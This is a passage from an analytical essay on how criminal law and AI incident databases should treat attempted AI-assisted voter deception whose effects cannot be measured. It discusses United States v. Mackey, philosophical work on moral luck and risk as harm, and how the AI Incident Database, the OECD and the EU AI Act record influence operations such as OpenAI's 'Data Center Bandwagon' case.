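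Logs also have gaps. They identify an account, which several people may share. They end when the user moves to another model, which OpenAI has warned that some operators do. They record what the user wanted on the day of the request, and that intent may later change.

The treatise chapter *Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts* lists the strength of the proof of intent among the factors that American courts weigh. The more clearly a prosecutor proves intent, the further from completion the acts can be. A New Zealand court took a narrower view, according to an Oxford University Press (2018) update to a criminal law textbook. It reasoned that clear intent cannot turn a merely preparatory act into an attempt, but that a court that knows the plan can tell with more certainty whether an act was preparation.

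The New Zealand view is more convincing. A log can establish that the user bought the phone list to send the false notice rather than to sell double glazing, but it does not bring the texts any closer to being sent. If logs could make up for missing conduct, a person who thinks aloud to a chatbot would be guilty of an attempt earlier than someone who makes the same plan silently.

### When the agreement is the crime

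Two people who plan a crime together can be guilty much sooner. A *conspiracy* is an agreement to commit a crime, and in English law the agreement itself is the criminal act. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, the conspirators need not do anything afterwards, and one who repents immediately is still guilty, though the court may reduce the sentence.

Some US statutes also require an *overt act*, a step by one of the conspirators to advance the scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Conspiracy Law* notes that this act need not itself be a crime. Suppose two people agree to send the false notice, in breach of some federal law, and one of them then asks a chatbot for the real polling date. The question would be innocent from a lone user, but here it could complete the crime of conspiracy. An overt act only has to confirm that the agreement was serious, whereas an attempt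 has to come close to completing the intended crime.

The usual justification is that groups are more dangerous than individuals. The US Supreme Court has reasoned that people who act together are more likely to succeed, less likely to back out, and able to carry out more complicated crimes.

### *United States v. Mackey*

In *United States v. Mackey* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reviewed a prosecution over fake voting instructions, none of which needed AI. The case depended entirely on whether there had been an agreement.

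In 2016 Douglass Mackey ran a pro-Trump Twitter account with about 51,000 followers under the name Ricky Vaughn. On 1 November, a week before the presidential election, he posted an image that looked like a Hillary Clinton campaign advertisement. It told her supporters to vote by texting "Hillary" to 59925. He posted a Spanish version just after midnight and reposted someone else's version later on 2 November.

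The Clinton campaign already knew about such images, which had been circulating on the message board 4chan. On 29 October it contacted the company that supplied its texting software, and by 2 November the company that controlled the number had set up an automatic reply saying that the advertisement did not come from the campaign. About 5,000 people texted the number, and about 98 percent of them received that reply. The government presented no evidence at trial that Mackey's tweets had tricked anyone into failing to vote.

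That leaves roughly 100 people who got no warning. Investigators almost never have such a precise list of people who responded to a voting lie, but they still could have learned little about turnout from it. Assuming turnout near 50 percent, a comparison of those 100 with the other 4,900 could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 14 percentage points. Some people on the list may also have texted out of curiosity, without believing the image.

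In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Mackey under 18 U.S.C. § 241, an 1870 law that makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire to injure anyone in the exercise of a constitutional right. This was apparently the first use of the law against election disinformation (Jurecic 2024, *Does a Civil Rights Law Prohibit Lies About Voting?*). The charge did not depend on anyone losing a vote, because the law requires a conspiracy and not actual harm, as the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *United States v. Mackey* points out.

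Mackey testified that he had wanted to annoy the media and the Clinton campaign, and thought anyone would know you can't vote from home. The jurors told the judge several times that they were not unanimous, but on 31 March 2023 they found him guilty. In October he was sentenced to seven months in prison. The *Harvard Law Review* comment criticises the trial because the judge apparently never asked the jury to decide whether the images were satire. She did instruct them to consider whether Mackey intended to further the conspiracy's criminal aim.

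On 9 July 2025 the appeals court reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal. Prosecutors had argued that Mackey joined a plan made in a private Twitter group called the War Room, where members discussed how to make the lie believable and how to keep Trump supporters from falling for it. But they had no proof that Mackey had read any of this. The group received over 600 messages a day, and only 12, all from 29 and 30 October, concerned the scheme. He had not posted in the group for two weeks. He had left two other groups where members discussed similar ideas, and the person whose image he reposted joined the War Room only later.

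Mackey had taken his two images from 4chan, where anyone could have found them. He also ignored the group's advice to say that only Clinton supporters could vote by text. The judges accepted that he might have seen the messages and joined in, but found it just as plausible that he had acted alone.

Courts usually give juries a lot of latitude in conspiracy cases because conspirators act in secret. The Second Circuit saw less reason to do so in Mackey's case, since the government had extensive access to his private messages and did not claim that he had met any of the other alleged conspirators. By the same reasoning, if investigators have nearly complete chat logs and the logs contain no incriminating message, that counts in the defendant's favour.

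The judges assumed, without deciding, that § 241 covers the conspiracy charged and that Brooklyn was a proper place for the trial, so they did not rule on whether deceiving voters is a crime under § 241 or how far the First Amendment protects election lies. Courthouse News' *Lack of evidence dooms far-right influencer's election interference conviction* (2025) could suggest otherwise, because it reported that the court "eventually agreed" with Mackey's lawyer, who had argued that the law does not reach deception. The court agreed only that the prosecution had to prove a conspiracy. It acknowledged evidence that Mackey may have intended, on his own, to make people cast invalid votes, but both sides accepted that posting the images alone would not violate § 241.

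The open question matters for the false polling date. At the appeal hearing, the prosecutor said § 241 covers a lie that "makes you think you have cast a ballot and you haven't", but not one that only affects how you think about using your vote. Someone who turns up a day late does not think they have voted, but they have lost the chance to vote. When Judge Raggi asked about a false report that a candidate had died, the prosecutor called it a "gray area". A false date seems closer to the core of the law than that, but the 2025 decision does not settle whether § 241 covers it.

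### One person, many personas

The War Room's members shared their posts and suggested ways to make the lie more believable. A single person can now do this with a chatbot, then have AI agents run fifty accounts that appear to belong to different voters. If § 241 does cover deception, a person who plans the lie with friends and sends it out commits a federal crime, but someone who does the same with software may not.

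Federal courts require at least two people to genuinely agree before there is a conspiracy. *Federal Conspiracy Law*, from the federal police training centre (FLETC), explains that an undercover officer or informant who only pretends to agree does not count, because that person lacks the criminal intent. The closest precedent for generated personas may be the one-person company. The law journal article *Federal criminal conspiracy* says that a sole stockholder in complete control of a corporation cannot conspire with it, because conspiracy requires "at least two autonomous persons". Fifty accounts that one person controls are not independent of that person either.

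The Model Penal Code takes a one-sided approach. Section 5.03 defines conspiracy by what the individual defendant does, so a person who agrees with somebody else to commit a crime is guilty even if the other party was only pretending. The jailed man in New York had no co-conspirator under the federal rule, because the other inmate never meant to kill anyone, but under the one-sided rule his own agreement would be enough. English law can reach a similar result on different grounds. The Crown Prosecution Service cites a case in which an undercover officer's motive did not prevent a conspiracy.

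Even the one-sided rule probably doesn't cover a person who knowingly runs all fifty accounts. It doesn't require a sincere partner, but the defendant must still agree with another person, and the operator knows there isn't one. The case is harder if someone agrees on a plan with an AI agent on a message board, thinking it is a human ally. This person is as willing as somebody fooled by an undercover officer, so a prosecutor could argue that the one-sided rule should apply. But the rule's wording still requires another person, and under the federal rule the argument would fail at once.

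Generated personas also make real conspiracies harder to prove. In Mackey's case, the judges wrote that posting images "precisely similar" to the War Room's would have been some evidence of an agreement. That inference is sensible when people write their own material, but much weaker if one operator can produce all the posts, or if two strangers can get nearly the same notice by giving the same model similar instructions. Fifty accounts that act in unison might belong to fifty conspirators or to one person with a script, so investigators have to find out how many people are involved before they can choose the charge.

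Lone operators may still be guilty of an attempt, or of a conduct-based offence if the legislature has written one. But the gap is odd, because if the operator asks a friend to press the button and the friend agrees, knowing what the texts are for, both could be charged with conspiracy.

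## Deciding whether an attempt should weigh as much as a harm

Where deceiving voters is a crime, sending out the false polling date is an attempt under any of the courts' tests. But most legal systems treat that attempt as less serious than the same act when a prosecutor can show that it kept people from voting. When the American philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote *Equal Punishment for Failed Attempts* (1995), California set the prison term for many failed attempts at half the maximum for the completed crime. Feinberg thought the two terms should be equal.

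### The argument from luck

In David Lewis's *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy. They are equally keen to kill and try equally hard, but Dee hits and Dum misses, so Dee gets the death penalty and Dum a short prison sentence. Lewis asks what could justify the difference. Dum is as wicked as Dee, and what he did was as dangerous. The extra penalty for success doesn't seem to add any deterrence either, because nobody who shoots to kill makes a separate choice about whether to hit.

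In Feinberg's version, a mosquito lands on the second gunman's nose as he pulls the trigger. The gunman deserves no credit for the mosquito, yet because of it he may serve five years instead of life. Feinberg holds that punishment should be proportional to blameworthiness, and the two men are equally to blame. He would remove the victim's death from the definition of the crime and replace murder with "Wrongful Homicidal Behavior", an offence that covers killing, trying to kill and creating an unreasonable risk of killing. This need not mean harsher sentences. If murderers get forty years and attempted murderers ten, a legislature could give both groups forty, ten or something in between.

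The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the underlying idea the *Control Principle*, which holds that people can be morally assessed only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. *Crime and Culpability* (2009), by Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan with Stephen Morse, builds a theory of criminal law on a similar idea. In this theory, what offenders deserve depends on the risks they knowingly took with other people's interests and their reasons for taking them, not on the results. The Model Penal Code is partly consistent with this view, since it prescribes the same punishment for attempts and completed crimes for at least some offences.

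The Control Principle is hard to limit. In *Moral Luck* (1979), Thomas Nagel uses the term "moral luck" for cases where we judge people for something that depended on factors beyond their control. A drunk driver who swerves onto an empty pavement has this kind of luck, because he would have killed a pedestrian had one been there. But luck also affects people's situations, their temperaments and the causes that shaped their choices. Someone who became a concentration camp officer might have lived harmlessly if he had moved to Argentina in 1930. Nagel argues that if we discount everything people did not control, we can judge almost nothing about them, not even their intentions.

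Lewis has a decent reason to disregard luck in results but not luck in circumstances. Circumstances can change how people are and what they do, so the officer who stayed and the man who emigrated acted differently. Whether Dee and Dum hit or missed makes no such difference, because both had finished acting once they pulled the trigger. Someone who cares about what people do can therefore disregard the bullet's path without also disregarding people's choices. The sender of the false date has likewise finished acting when the texts go out.

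### Reasons to give results weight

Two of the usual defences of lighter sentences for attempts are weak. The first is that a person who has failed once and already faces the full penalty has nothing to lose by trying again. Lewis answers that courts can punish two attempts more than one. The second is that success shows the attempt was wholehearted. Lewis agrees that wholehearted attempts deserve more punishment, but success is poor evidence of them. Even if older criminals were more wholehearted on average, it would seem unfair to lengthen their sentences because of their age. In cases of AI misuse, prompt logs are often better evidence of determination than success is.

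In a leading American textbook, Feinberg found the maxim that there can be no crime without harm. He accepts that legislators should ban only conduct that tends to harm other people, but it does not follow that courts should enforce the ban only when someone gets hurt.

The appeal to common opinion deserves more respect. Almost every developed legal system separates attempts from completed crimes, and most punish attempts less. George Fletcher, a law professor who defends this practice, concedes that "We cannot adequately explain why harm matters, but matter it does." He adds that a person who tried to kill and missed should feel shame, whereas guilt belongs to those who did harm. Feinberg doubts this, because an Othello who shot at Desdemona and just missed would surely feel guilty a few hours later, and there would be something wrong with him if he didn't. Feinberg also points out that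 whether a rule is popular and whether it is rational are different questions, although a legislature has to consider both before changing the law. That seems right, but people who keep returning to a belief after hearing the arguments against it may be noticing something the arguments leave out.

The most likely reason to weigh a harm more heavily than an attempt is what happens to the victims. Lewis remarks in a footnote that Dee, who killed his victim, violated both the right not to be harmed and the right not to be endangered, while Dum, who shot and missed, violated only the second. The family of a man who was killed has a complaint that the family of a man who was shot at and missed does not. Abdul Aziz (2002), in *Punishment as Response to Harm*, defends lighter punishment for attempts and calls the objection that this makes punishment depend on luck misconceived.

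Antony Duff, a British philosopher of criminal law, argues that a failed attempt is itself different from a successful one. As Adriana Placani (2017) summarises his view in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, an act that aims at harm is structured by the intention to cause that harm, so a failed attempt lacks the harm it was structured around. In *Criminal Attempts* (1996), Duff argues that a lighter sentence for a failed attempt can express relief that the harm did not happen, whereas identical sentences for failed and successful attempts would suggest that it made no difference whether the victim lived.

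These are good reasons for the law to acknowledge what happened to the victim. They are weaker reasons for doing so by giving Dee extra years in prison, since a court could instead acknowledge it in its judgment or by awarding compensation. They also depend on knowing whether there was a victim, because people can't express relief that no votes were lost without knowing whether any were.

### Lewis's penal lottery

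Lewis thought all the familiar defences failed, so he constructed a new one. He asks us to imagine a *penal lottery*, a punishment that consists of a risk. Decimation was a real example, in which every soldier in a mutinous regiment faced a one-in-ten chance of execution. Lewis then moves from an open lottery to the present law in six steps, and claims that none of them makes the system more or less just.

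1. Everyone who attempts murder draws a straw, whether or not the victim died. The odds match the risk to the victim, so a criminal who created an 80 percent chance of death draws from eight short straws and two long ones. A short straw means death and a long one means freedom.
2. An official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the result secret unless the court convicts.
3. The official announces the result straight away.
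4. Winners get a short prison sentence instead of going free, so that people take the trial seriously even when they know that the defendant has won.
5. The official stages an exact re-enactment of the crime instead of drawing straws. If the stand-in victim dies, the criminal loses.
6. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment. If the real victim died, the criminal dies. Otherwise he gets the short sentence.

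The sixth system is existing law. On this reading, Dee and Dum were both punished with the same gamble, which Dee lost.

Calling the punishments equal is still strange when one man is dead. Lewis imagines a debate about it. One side replies that we already accept lotteries as equal treatment when a burden cannot be divided, and that two prisoners with the same sentence never suffer exactly the same amount. The other side answers that we would be deliberately adding to life's unfairness. Lewis thinks the first side is winning the argument but the second is somehow right. He concludes that the present practice is probably unjust, but he does not understand why.

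*Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019), the notes for an undergraduate course at Pomona College, records another objection. One student suggested reversing the penalties so that killers get the short sentence and those who miss get the long one. Everybody would still be in the same lottery, yet the result looks absurd. Lewis partly anticipated this. He admits that reversal would be just as good if the risk to the victim were fifty-fifty, or if we did not care about matching the criminal's risk to the victim's. At any other odds the match fails, since a gunman who gave his victim an 80 percent chance of dying would face only a 20 percent chance of the long sentence. The concession is still awkward, because if the death is only a way of deciding who gets the long sentence, we should have no objection to the reversed lottery in the fifty-fifty case, and most people would object strongly.

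Lewis does give some reasons to want a lottery, though another student complained that he gives none. Answering a risk with a risk makes the point of the punishment clear, and letting the outcome of the crime serve as the lottery spares the court from calculating how dangerous a shot was. But a fixed sentence for everyone who tries to kill would also avoid that calculation, without leaving the punishment to chance.

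Even if the argument succeeds, it does not support the view that results make offenders worse. Lewis insists that the victim's death has no more bearing on Dee's guilt than drawing a short straw would.

### When nobody can see the straw

Philosophers who write about failed attempts normally stipulate the outcome. For example, everybody knows that Dum missed and that his enemy is alive. Philosophers disagree only about whether the outcome should count. When an effect cannot be measured, the outcome is unknown, which causes more trouble for some theories than for others.

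Feinberg's account has the least difficulty with unknown results, because if results have no bearing on punishment, a court does not need to know them. Nagel's account of ordinary moral judgement is harder to apply. He says that we can assess a choice in one way beforehand, but that another assessment must wait for the outcome. His example is a parent who has left a baby in a running bath and who knows, while rushing up the stairs, that this was either mere carelessness or something awful. The sender of the false date never learns the outcome. Nagel also suggests that we seem to judge people by multiplying their fault by the seriousness of the result. Taken literally, this would clear Dum completely, and it could not be calculated for the sender, because the seriousness of the result is unknown.

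Harms that can't be proved cause the most trouble for the lottery. In the sixth step, Lewis adds the condition that the criminal must not be able to find out the result before deciding whether to commit the crime. Suppose a court counts every unproved harm as a win for the defendant. A sender who understands that nobody can trace a lost vote then knows in advance that he will get the short sentence, even if his message keeps fifty people from voting. This system reliably rewards people for choosing untraceable harms, so even someone whom Lewis had convinced would have no reason to defend it.

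One could return to the fifth step and re-enact the deception on stand-in voters, roughly as in Barton's campus mock election, but the stand-ins there had little to lose. The first step requires the court to measure the risk directly, which seemed almost impossible to Lewis even for a single gunshot.

Whether a mass message harms anyone also depends less on chance than whether a gunshot does. Suppose each of the ten thousand recipients independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing a vote because of the text. The expected loss is five votes, and the chance that nobody loses one is (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000, or less than 1 percent. The sender would almost certainly have harmed somebody, but nobody could show it, because a study with an equally large comparison group could reliably detect only a loss of about 200 votes or more.

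Now suppose the chance is 1 in 100,000. The probability that nobody loses a vote rises to about 90 percent, but the study looks the same. "Unmeasurable" therefore covers some attempts that almost certainly did harm and others that probably did none. Treating them all like Dum's missed shot means assuming that none did harm, which is the assumption most favourable to the sender.

### The voter who ignored the notice

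One way to handle the unmeasured outcome is to count exposure to a risk as a harm in itself. All ten thousand recipients would then have been harmed when the message arrived, and nobody would need to study turnout.

*Is Risk a Harm?* (Finkelstein 2003) makes the best-known argument that exposing someone to risk is itself a harm. An airline that fails to repair an engine puts its passengers in a group more likely to die, and they would prefer to be in the safer group. If people are worse off when their preferences are not met, the passengers are worse off during the flight, even if the plane lands safely.

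A recipient might read the false notice, remember the real date from a leaflet, delete the text and vote on Tuesday. She would still rather not have been on the sender's list, so on Finkelstein's view she has suffered a harm, though perhaps a small one.

Joseph Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, argues that being put at risk is not in itself a harm. In his central case, a woman plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate, the gun does not fire, and she never does it again. On the usual definition, an event harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been, and the housemate is no worse off. The housemate wants not to be at risk, but only because she doesn't want to be hurt. Bowen compares her to a man who hopes for snow so that he can ski. If it snows and he doesn't go skiing, the snow has done him no good. On this reasoning, if a voter wants to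 avoid false notices only so that she can vote, and she does vote, the attempt to mislead her has not harmed her.

Bowen still thinks that playing roulette with a sleeping person matters morally, but not because it harms her. The same reasoning applies to the voter, so one can deny that she was harmed without excusing the sender.

It is also hard to decide how big her risk was. Among all recipients it may have been 1 in 2,000, but among recipients with a leaflet on the fridge it was close to zero, and she belongs to both groups. Thomas Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), raises a related difficulty. He imagines a perfect predictor who can already see that a dangerous machine will not fire. Someone who knew of the prediction and was looking after the potential victim's interests would pay nothing to remove the risk. H. Orri Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself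 be a harm*, replies that if such a prediction is possible, there was no risk to begin with. He understands risk as the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows all the relevant facts.

This preserves the idea that risk can be a harm, but makes it useless for counting. If the leaflet meant the voter could never have fallen for the text, she faced no risk and suffered no harm. A recipient who almost stayed at home did face a risk, and so was harmed. To count the harms, an investigator would have to find out how close each of ten thousand people came to believing the text, which is harder than finding out how many of them failed to vote.

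Placani's account suits the sender's case better, because it concerns people who deliberately impose a risk on others, without consent and in order to harm them. She argues that some such acts deny the victim's moral status and so set back an interest in dignity. A sender who tries to trick a woman out of her vote seems to treat her with contempt, even if she laughs at the text. But Placani's account applies only when the act really increases the likelihood of harm, which excludes a recipient who had already voted by post, though the sender held her in the same contempt. And if the harm is to dignity, it is a different kind of loss from a lost vote, so it would make no sense to add the two together.

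The debate is still open. Yan Kai Zhou defends a view like Finkelstein's in *Undesirably risky affairs* but acknowledges that it is widely unpopular. Matthew Adler's *Risk, Death and Harm* (2003) argues that if tort or criminal liability requires harm, nobody should be liable merely for putting others into a group with a higher rate of injury. On balance, Bowen's argument is stronger, at least for the voter with the leaflet. If she spent ten minutes checking the county website or lay awake worrying about who had her number, those are ordinary harms that she could report.

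### Separating blame from accounting

Denying that the voter suffered a harm lets the sender off lightly only if blame depends on harm. Feinberg describes a chain of reasoning that confuses blame with harm. It moves from the thought that Sadie is more blameworthy than Sally to the inference that Sadie is to blame for more, and then to the assumption that she must have done more damage. But "more blameworthy" describes the person, while "to blame for more" describes a list of consequences. On Michael Zimmerman's similar view, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a murderer is responsible for a death and a failed murderer is not, but the two can be equally blameworthy.

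Feinberg thinks the confusion comes from tort law, where a court adds up losses to decide what someone must pay. Even within tort law, *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023) challenges the rule that a negligence claim requires an injury. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars write about new work, the paper argues that harm should be a condition of compensation but not of having a claim. On that view, the voter could complain that the sender wronged her even though she had lost nothing.

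A total of harms done with AI is much more like Feinberg's bill than like a verdict, because it is supposed to describe what happened to people. One can therefore hold the sender as blameworthy as someone who provably kept fifty voters at home, and still refuse to count fifty lost votes, or even one. People who feel that an attempt deserves punishment may also be tempted to invent a harm to justify it. *Punishing Attempts*, a section of a criminal law treatise, describes theorists who justify punishing attempts by the social harm they cause, such as disturbing the public's peace. Some attempts do cause such harm, but an attempt that nobody noticed does not.

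One way to fill in the entry is to discount by probability, multiplying the size of the possible harm by its likelihood. This is sensible when the likelihood is known, as it often is in insurance, and it resembles Lewis's view that punishment should increase with the risk imposed. But here the likelihood is a guess. If one text in 2,000 prevents a vote, the ten thousand texts prevent five votes, and if one in 100,000 does, they prevent a tenth of a vote. If the record keeper applies the halved turnout from Barton's mock election and assumes that 60 percent of recipients would normally vote, the loss is 3,000 votes. The estimate can range from a tenth of a vote to 3,000 votes, depending mostly on who makes it.

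The record keeper could instead treat the case as a completed harm, on the grounds that a wrongdoer should not benefit from uncertainty he created. This has some appeal as a rule about blame, but it would put a claim in the record that nobody knows to be true. Feinberg's proposal does not support it, because he wanted to remove the death from the definition of the crime, not to presume that one had occurred. He also saw how odd it would be to announce that Jones had murdered Smith while Smith was still alive. A later reader could mistake the presumed loss for evidence and cite it as proof that AI-written lies keep people from voting, which the investigators could not establish.

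That leaves a separate category for attempts whose effects are unknown. The best objection is that people adding up harms will skip these entries or count them as zero, so senders who choose untraceable harms will benefit from the record as much as they would from the rigged lottery. Record keepers can reduce this problem by noting what the sender intended, how many people the message reached and the largest effect consistent with the evidence. These details can't and shouldn't be turned into a number, but they would at least keep a serious attempt to disenfranchise ten thousand people from looking like a prank.

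A judge has to choose a sentence even when the effect of an attempt is unknown. This is not a problem if the law punishes the conduct itself, but if the legislature has reserved a heavier penalty for cases in which somebody lost a vote, a sender whose effect cannot be measured gets the lighter one. That is right in a criminal court, because the defendant should have the benefit of the doubt, but an editor has no such reason to record an unproved harm as no harm.

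## Recording an attempt in an incident database or an official report

A judge who cannot tell what an attempt changed still has to choose a sentence, and an editor in the same position has to choose a category. The AI Incident Database publishes detailed instructions for its editors, and Atherton and McGregor issued the second version of them on 1 October 2026. Their governing principle is that the database records public allegations of harm or near harm and does not rule on whether each allegation is true. An event becomes an *incident* if the editor can answer yes to five questions:

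1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Does the source establish that an AI system was involved, even if nobody knows which model?
3. Did the AI help to cause the harmful event? The practical test is whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.
4. Is there harm or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience, to some identifiable person, institution or social system?
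5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The text message with the false polling date easily passes the first question, and it passes the second if the developer or the sender reveals that a chatbot wrote it. It may well fail the third, the causal test, because anybody can type one sentence with the wrong day in it. An editor who applies that test strictly should leave the message out even if it prevented five hundred votes. Ten thousand different notices written with a model, each in the recipient's language and naming the recipient's polling place, would be much more likely to get into the database. When the effect is unknown, the test becomes even stranger, because the editor has to judge whether a harm that may not have happened would have happened without AI.

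The fourth question causes the most trouble. If no harm or near harm is identifiable, the editor can file the material as an *issue*, which the guide defines as an alleged harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". The words "or be detected" seem to cover an effect that cannot be measured. But the guide's examples of issues are things like a paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack, and the instructions for the submission form reserve the label for a hazard or concern "without a qualifying event", whereas the delivery of ten thousand texts is clearly an event.

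Near harm doesn't fit either, because it requires an outside intervention, and nothing stopped the texts. A chatbot's refusal wouldn't count, since it is a built-in safeguard. The case is less clear when the developer's own investigators notice the user and close the account. They aren't part of the model, but Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and organisational workflows, which would make the investigators part of the safeguard. It makes sense to leave out safeguards that work, because if every refusal counted as a near harm, the developers with the best protections would have the longest records.

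### Rules for deliberate misuse

The guide has separate rules for several kinds of misuse, and they differ in how much harm the editor has to find.

An attempted exploit (an attack on a weakness in an AI system) can count as near harm even if it fails. A real target must have entered a documented chain of events in which harm was credible, and an outside intervention, a failed step or some independent circumstance must have prevented that harm. Allowing a "failed step" is looser than the general rule, because the failure could be the attacker's own mistake. Editors should not treat every blocked probe as near harm.

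With scams, an incident may begin when the deceptive material reaches a target, whether or not money changes hands.

The rule for political images and videos is stricter. Memes, attack images and troll posts do not qualify merely because they are political, misleading or offensive, and clearly labelled satire is normally excluded. The editor has to find a bounded use of the material and a documented adverse consequence for a person, an institution, a political process or the "epistemic environment". One of the guide's examples of an incident is a fake video of a candidate that circulates and prompts an official complaint. The complaint proves that somebody noticed the video but not that it changed a vote, though a candidate shown in a fake is arguably harmed even if voters are unaffected.

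Under the guide, an influence operation counts as an incident when a source documents a bounded campaign in which AI materially helped to create, translate, target or distribute deceptive content "tied to reputational, political, institutional, financial, or epistemic harm". *Epistemic* means related to knowledge, and an event harms "epistemic integrity" when it leaves a particular group, institution or process significantly less able to find out what is true, check it or reason from it.

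Taken literally, that definition is demanding, because somebody's ability to know things must have got worse. But there is no agreed way to observe this, so an editor can meet the requirement by describing the campaign as deceptive. The phrase "tied to" is also weaker than "caused". As a result, the record can assert a harm that nobody has measured.

### The "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign

In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned, both likely to have originated in China. One group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", was probably run by a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments.

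The operators wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese asking ChatGPT for short English comments and cartoons in which supposed Americans complained that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. Accounts that were probably fake posted these on X, next to links to genuine news stories. Some comic strips drew on a regional newspaper's reporting about a grid operator's capacity auctions, which pay power suppliers to be available in future. ChatGPT refused the operators' request for insults directed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. It did polish their work reports, one of which discussed how to build believable personas on Facebook and keep backup accounts in case the platform closed some. The campaign included a deployed attempt, a refused request and much preparation.

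OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity" for the campaign, and wrote that the campaign mattered because it showed which narratives the operators were testing, not because it appeared to have shifted opinion. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also reported that the two campaigns OpenAI described did not appear to have been effective.

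The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1580* (2026) combines the campaign with the second one, "Tech and Tariffs". Its title and description are careful, using "reportedly" and "apparent" where appropriate, but its list of harmed parties is not. The list includes the general public of the United States, social media users, people participating in US debates about AI policy, communities debating data centres, and epistemic integrity. The record has no information about how many people saw the posts. Its incident date, 10 June 2026, is the day OpenAI published its findings, although the posts must have come earlier.

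The word "Alleged" in front of the list is not enough to defend the record, because someone has to have made the allegation. OpenAI alleged only that the operators had tried to manipulate these people, and reported that they had apparently failed.

A better defence is that the deception was itself the harm. Anyone who read the posts was misled about who was talking, whatever they went on to think about data centres. That may have wronged those readers, but it is harder to call it a material impairment of what the American public is able to know, given how few people seem to have engaged with the posts. The campaign also "used facts that happen to be true", according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026), and The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI said the operation had not created the debate. A reader who followed a link to the genuine news story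 may have ended up better informed about electricity prices, though still misled about who had posted the link.

Opinion did move sharply over this period. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites two polls by the news site Heatmap. In August 2025 registered voters were evenly split on having a data centre built near them. By May 2026, 21 percent were in favour and 71 percent against. Masley thinks the evidence for a significant Chinese role is weak and calls the bot farms ineffective. He is probably right, because accounts that few people noticed cannot have produced a change of that size. But nobody could isolate their tiny contribution from such a large swing, and a reader who saw the poll alongside the list of harmed parties might wrongly conclude that the accounts caused it.

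### The OECD's two categories

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, splits events into incidents and hazards, and Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, reproduce the exact wording. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

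- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition of a hazard lists the same harms, but uses the phrase "could plausibly lead to". An influence operation can qualify only through harm to "communities" or a breach of rights. On the published evidence, Data Center Bandwagon is a hazard, because somebody could plausibly do real damage with these methods but nobody has shown that these operators did.

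The OECD also runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases from news reports and where the distinction has broken down. The monitor's entry on OpenAI's June findings, the OECD's *Chinese Propagandists Use ChatGPT for Anti-Tariff Influence Campaigns in US* (2026), notes that the campaigns had "minimal impact" but still classes them as an incident, on the grounds that they harmed communities by spreading propaganda. In August the monitor added a network of about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts on X, of which 200 used AI-generated content about data centres and energy policy. The OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026) says that the harm "is realized, not just potential", because the bots were actively posting and influencing narratives.

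Posting is conduct, but it is unclear whether the posts influenced anybody. Both explanations are labelled "AI generated", and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view, so it would be unfair to hold its experts responsible for the reasoning. But anyone who downloads the incidents will get the classification, probably without the warning.

The experts did consider harms that are hard to measure. OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an article introducing the definitions, gives reputational harm as an example of something harder to quantify than financial loss. Data Center Bandwagon poses a different problem because the American public may have lost nothing to it, whereas a surgeon disgraced by a deepfake has certainly lost something, even if nobody can measure the loss. The proposed reporting framework doesn't obviously help either. Perset and colleagues started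 with 88 criteria from four existing schemes and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory. The criteria they group under harm cover its severity, type and impact, which an editor can't describe without first deciding that a harm occurred.

### What companies must report

Legal reporting duties are narrower, because companies can be penalized for ignoring them. The best known is Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report "serious incidents" to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists the first purpose of reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities spot potentially harmful patterns, and the second as accountability.

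The Act's reporting duty depends on outcomes, although early warning would be a reason to report attempts too. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights. A false voting notice could plausibly meet only the last of these. It requires a breach of the law but not a measured loss, so a regulator might find it met without counting lost votes. Reporting deadlines run from two to fifteen days depending on the type and severity of the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker. A reasonable likelihood that the provider's system caused the incident is enough to require a report, but an incident must have occurred.

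The duty to report under Article 73 was due to take effect in August 2026. Its wording has not changed, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III to the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Until then, it is unclear which systems the duty covers. The same amendments send some reports to the Commission's AI Office instead of national authorities, including reports about most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

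Annex III lists systems intended to influence how people vote. An ordinary chatbot is not intended for that, but under Article 25 a person who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations. On one reading, someone who repurposed a chatbot to mislead voters could therefore have a legal duty to report their own misuse.

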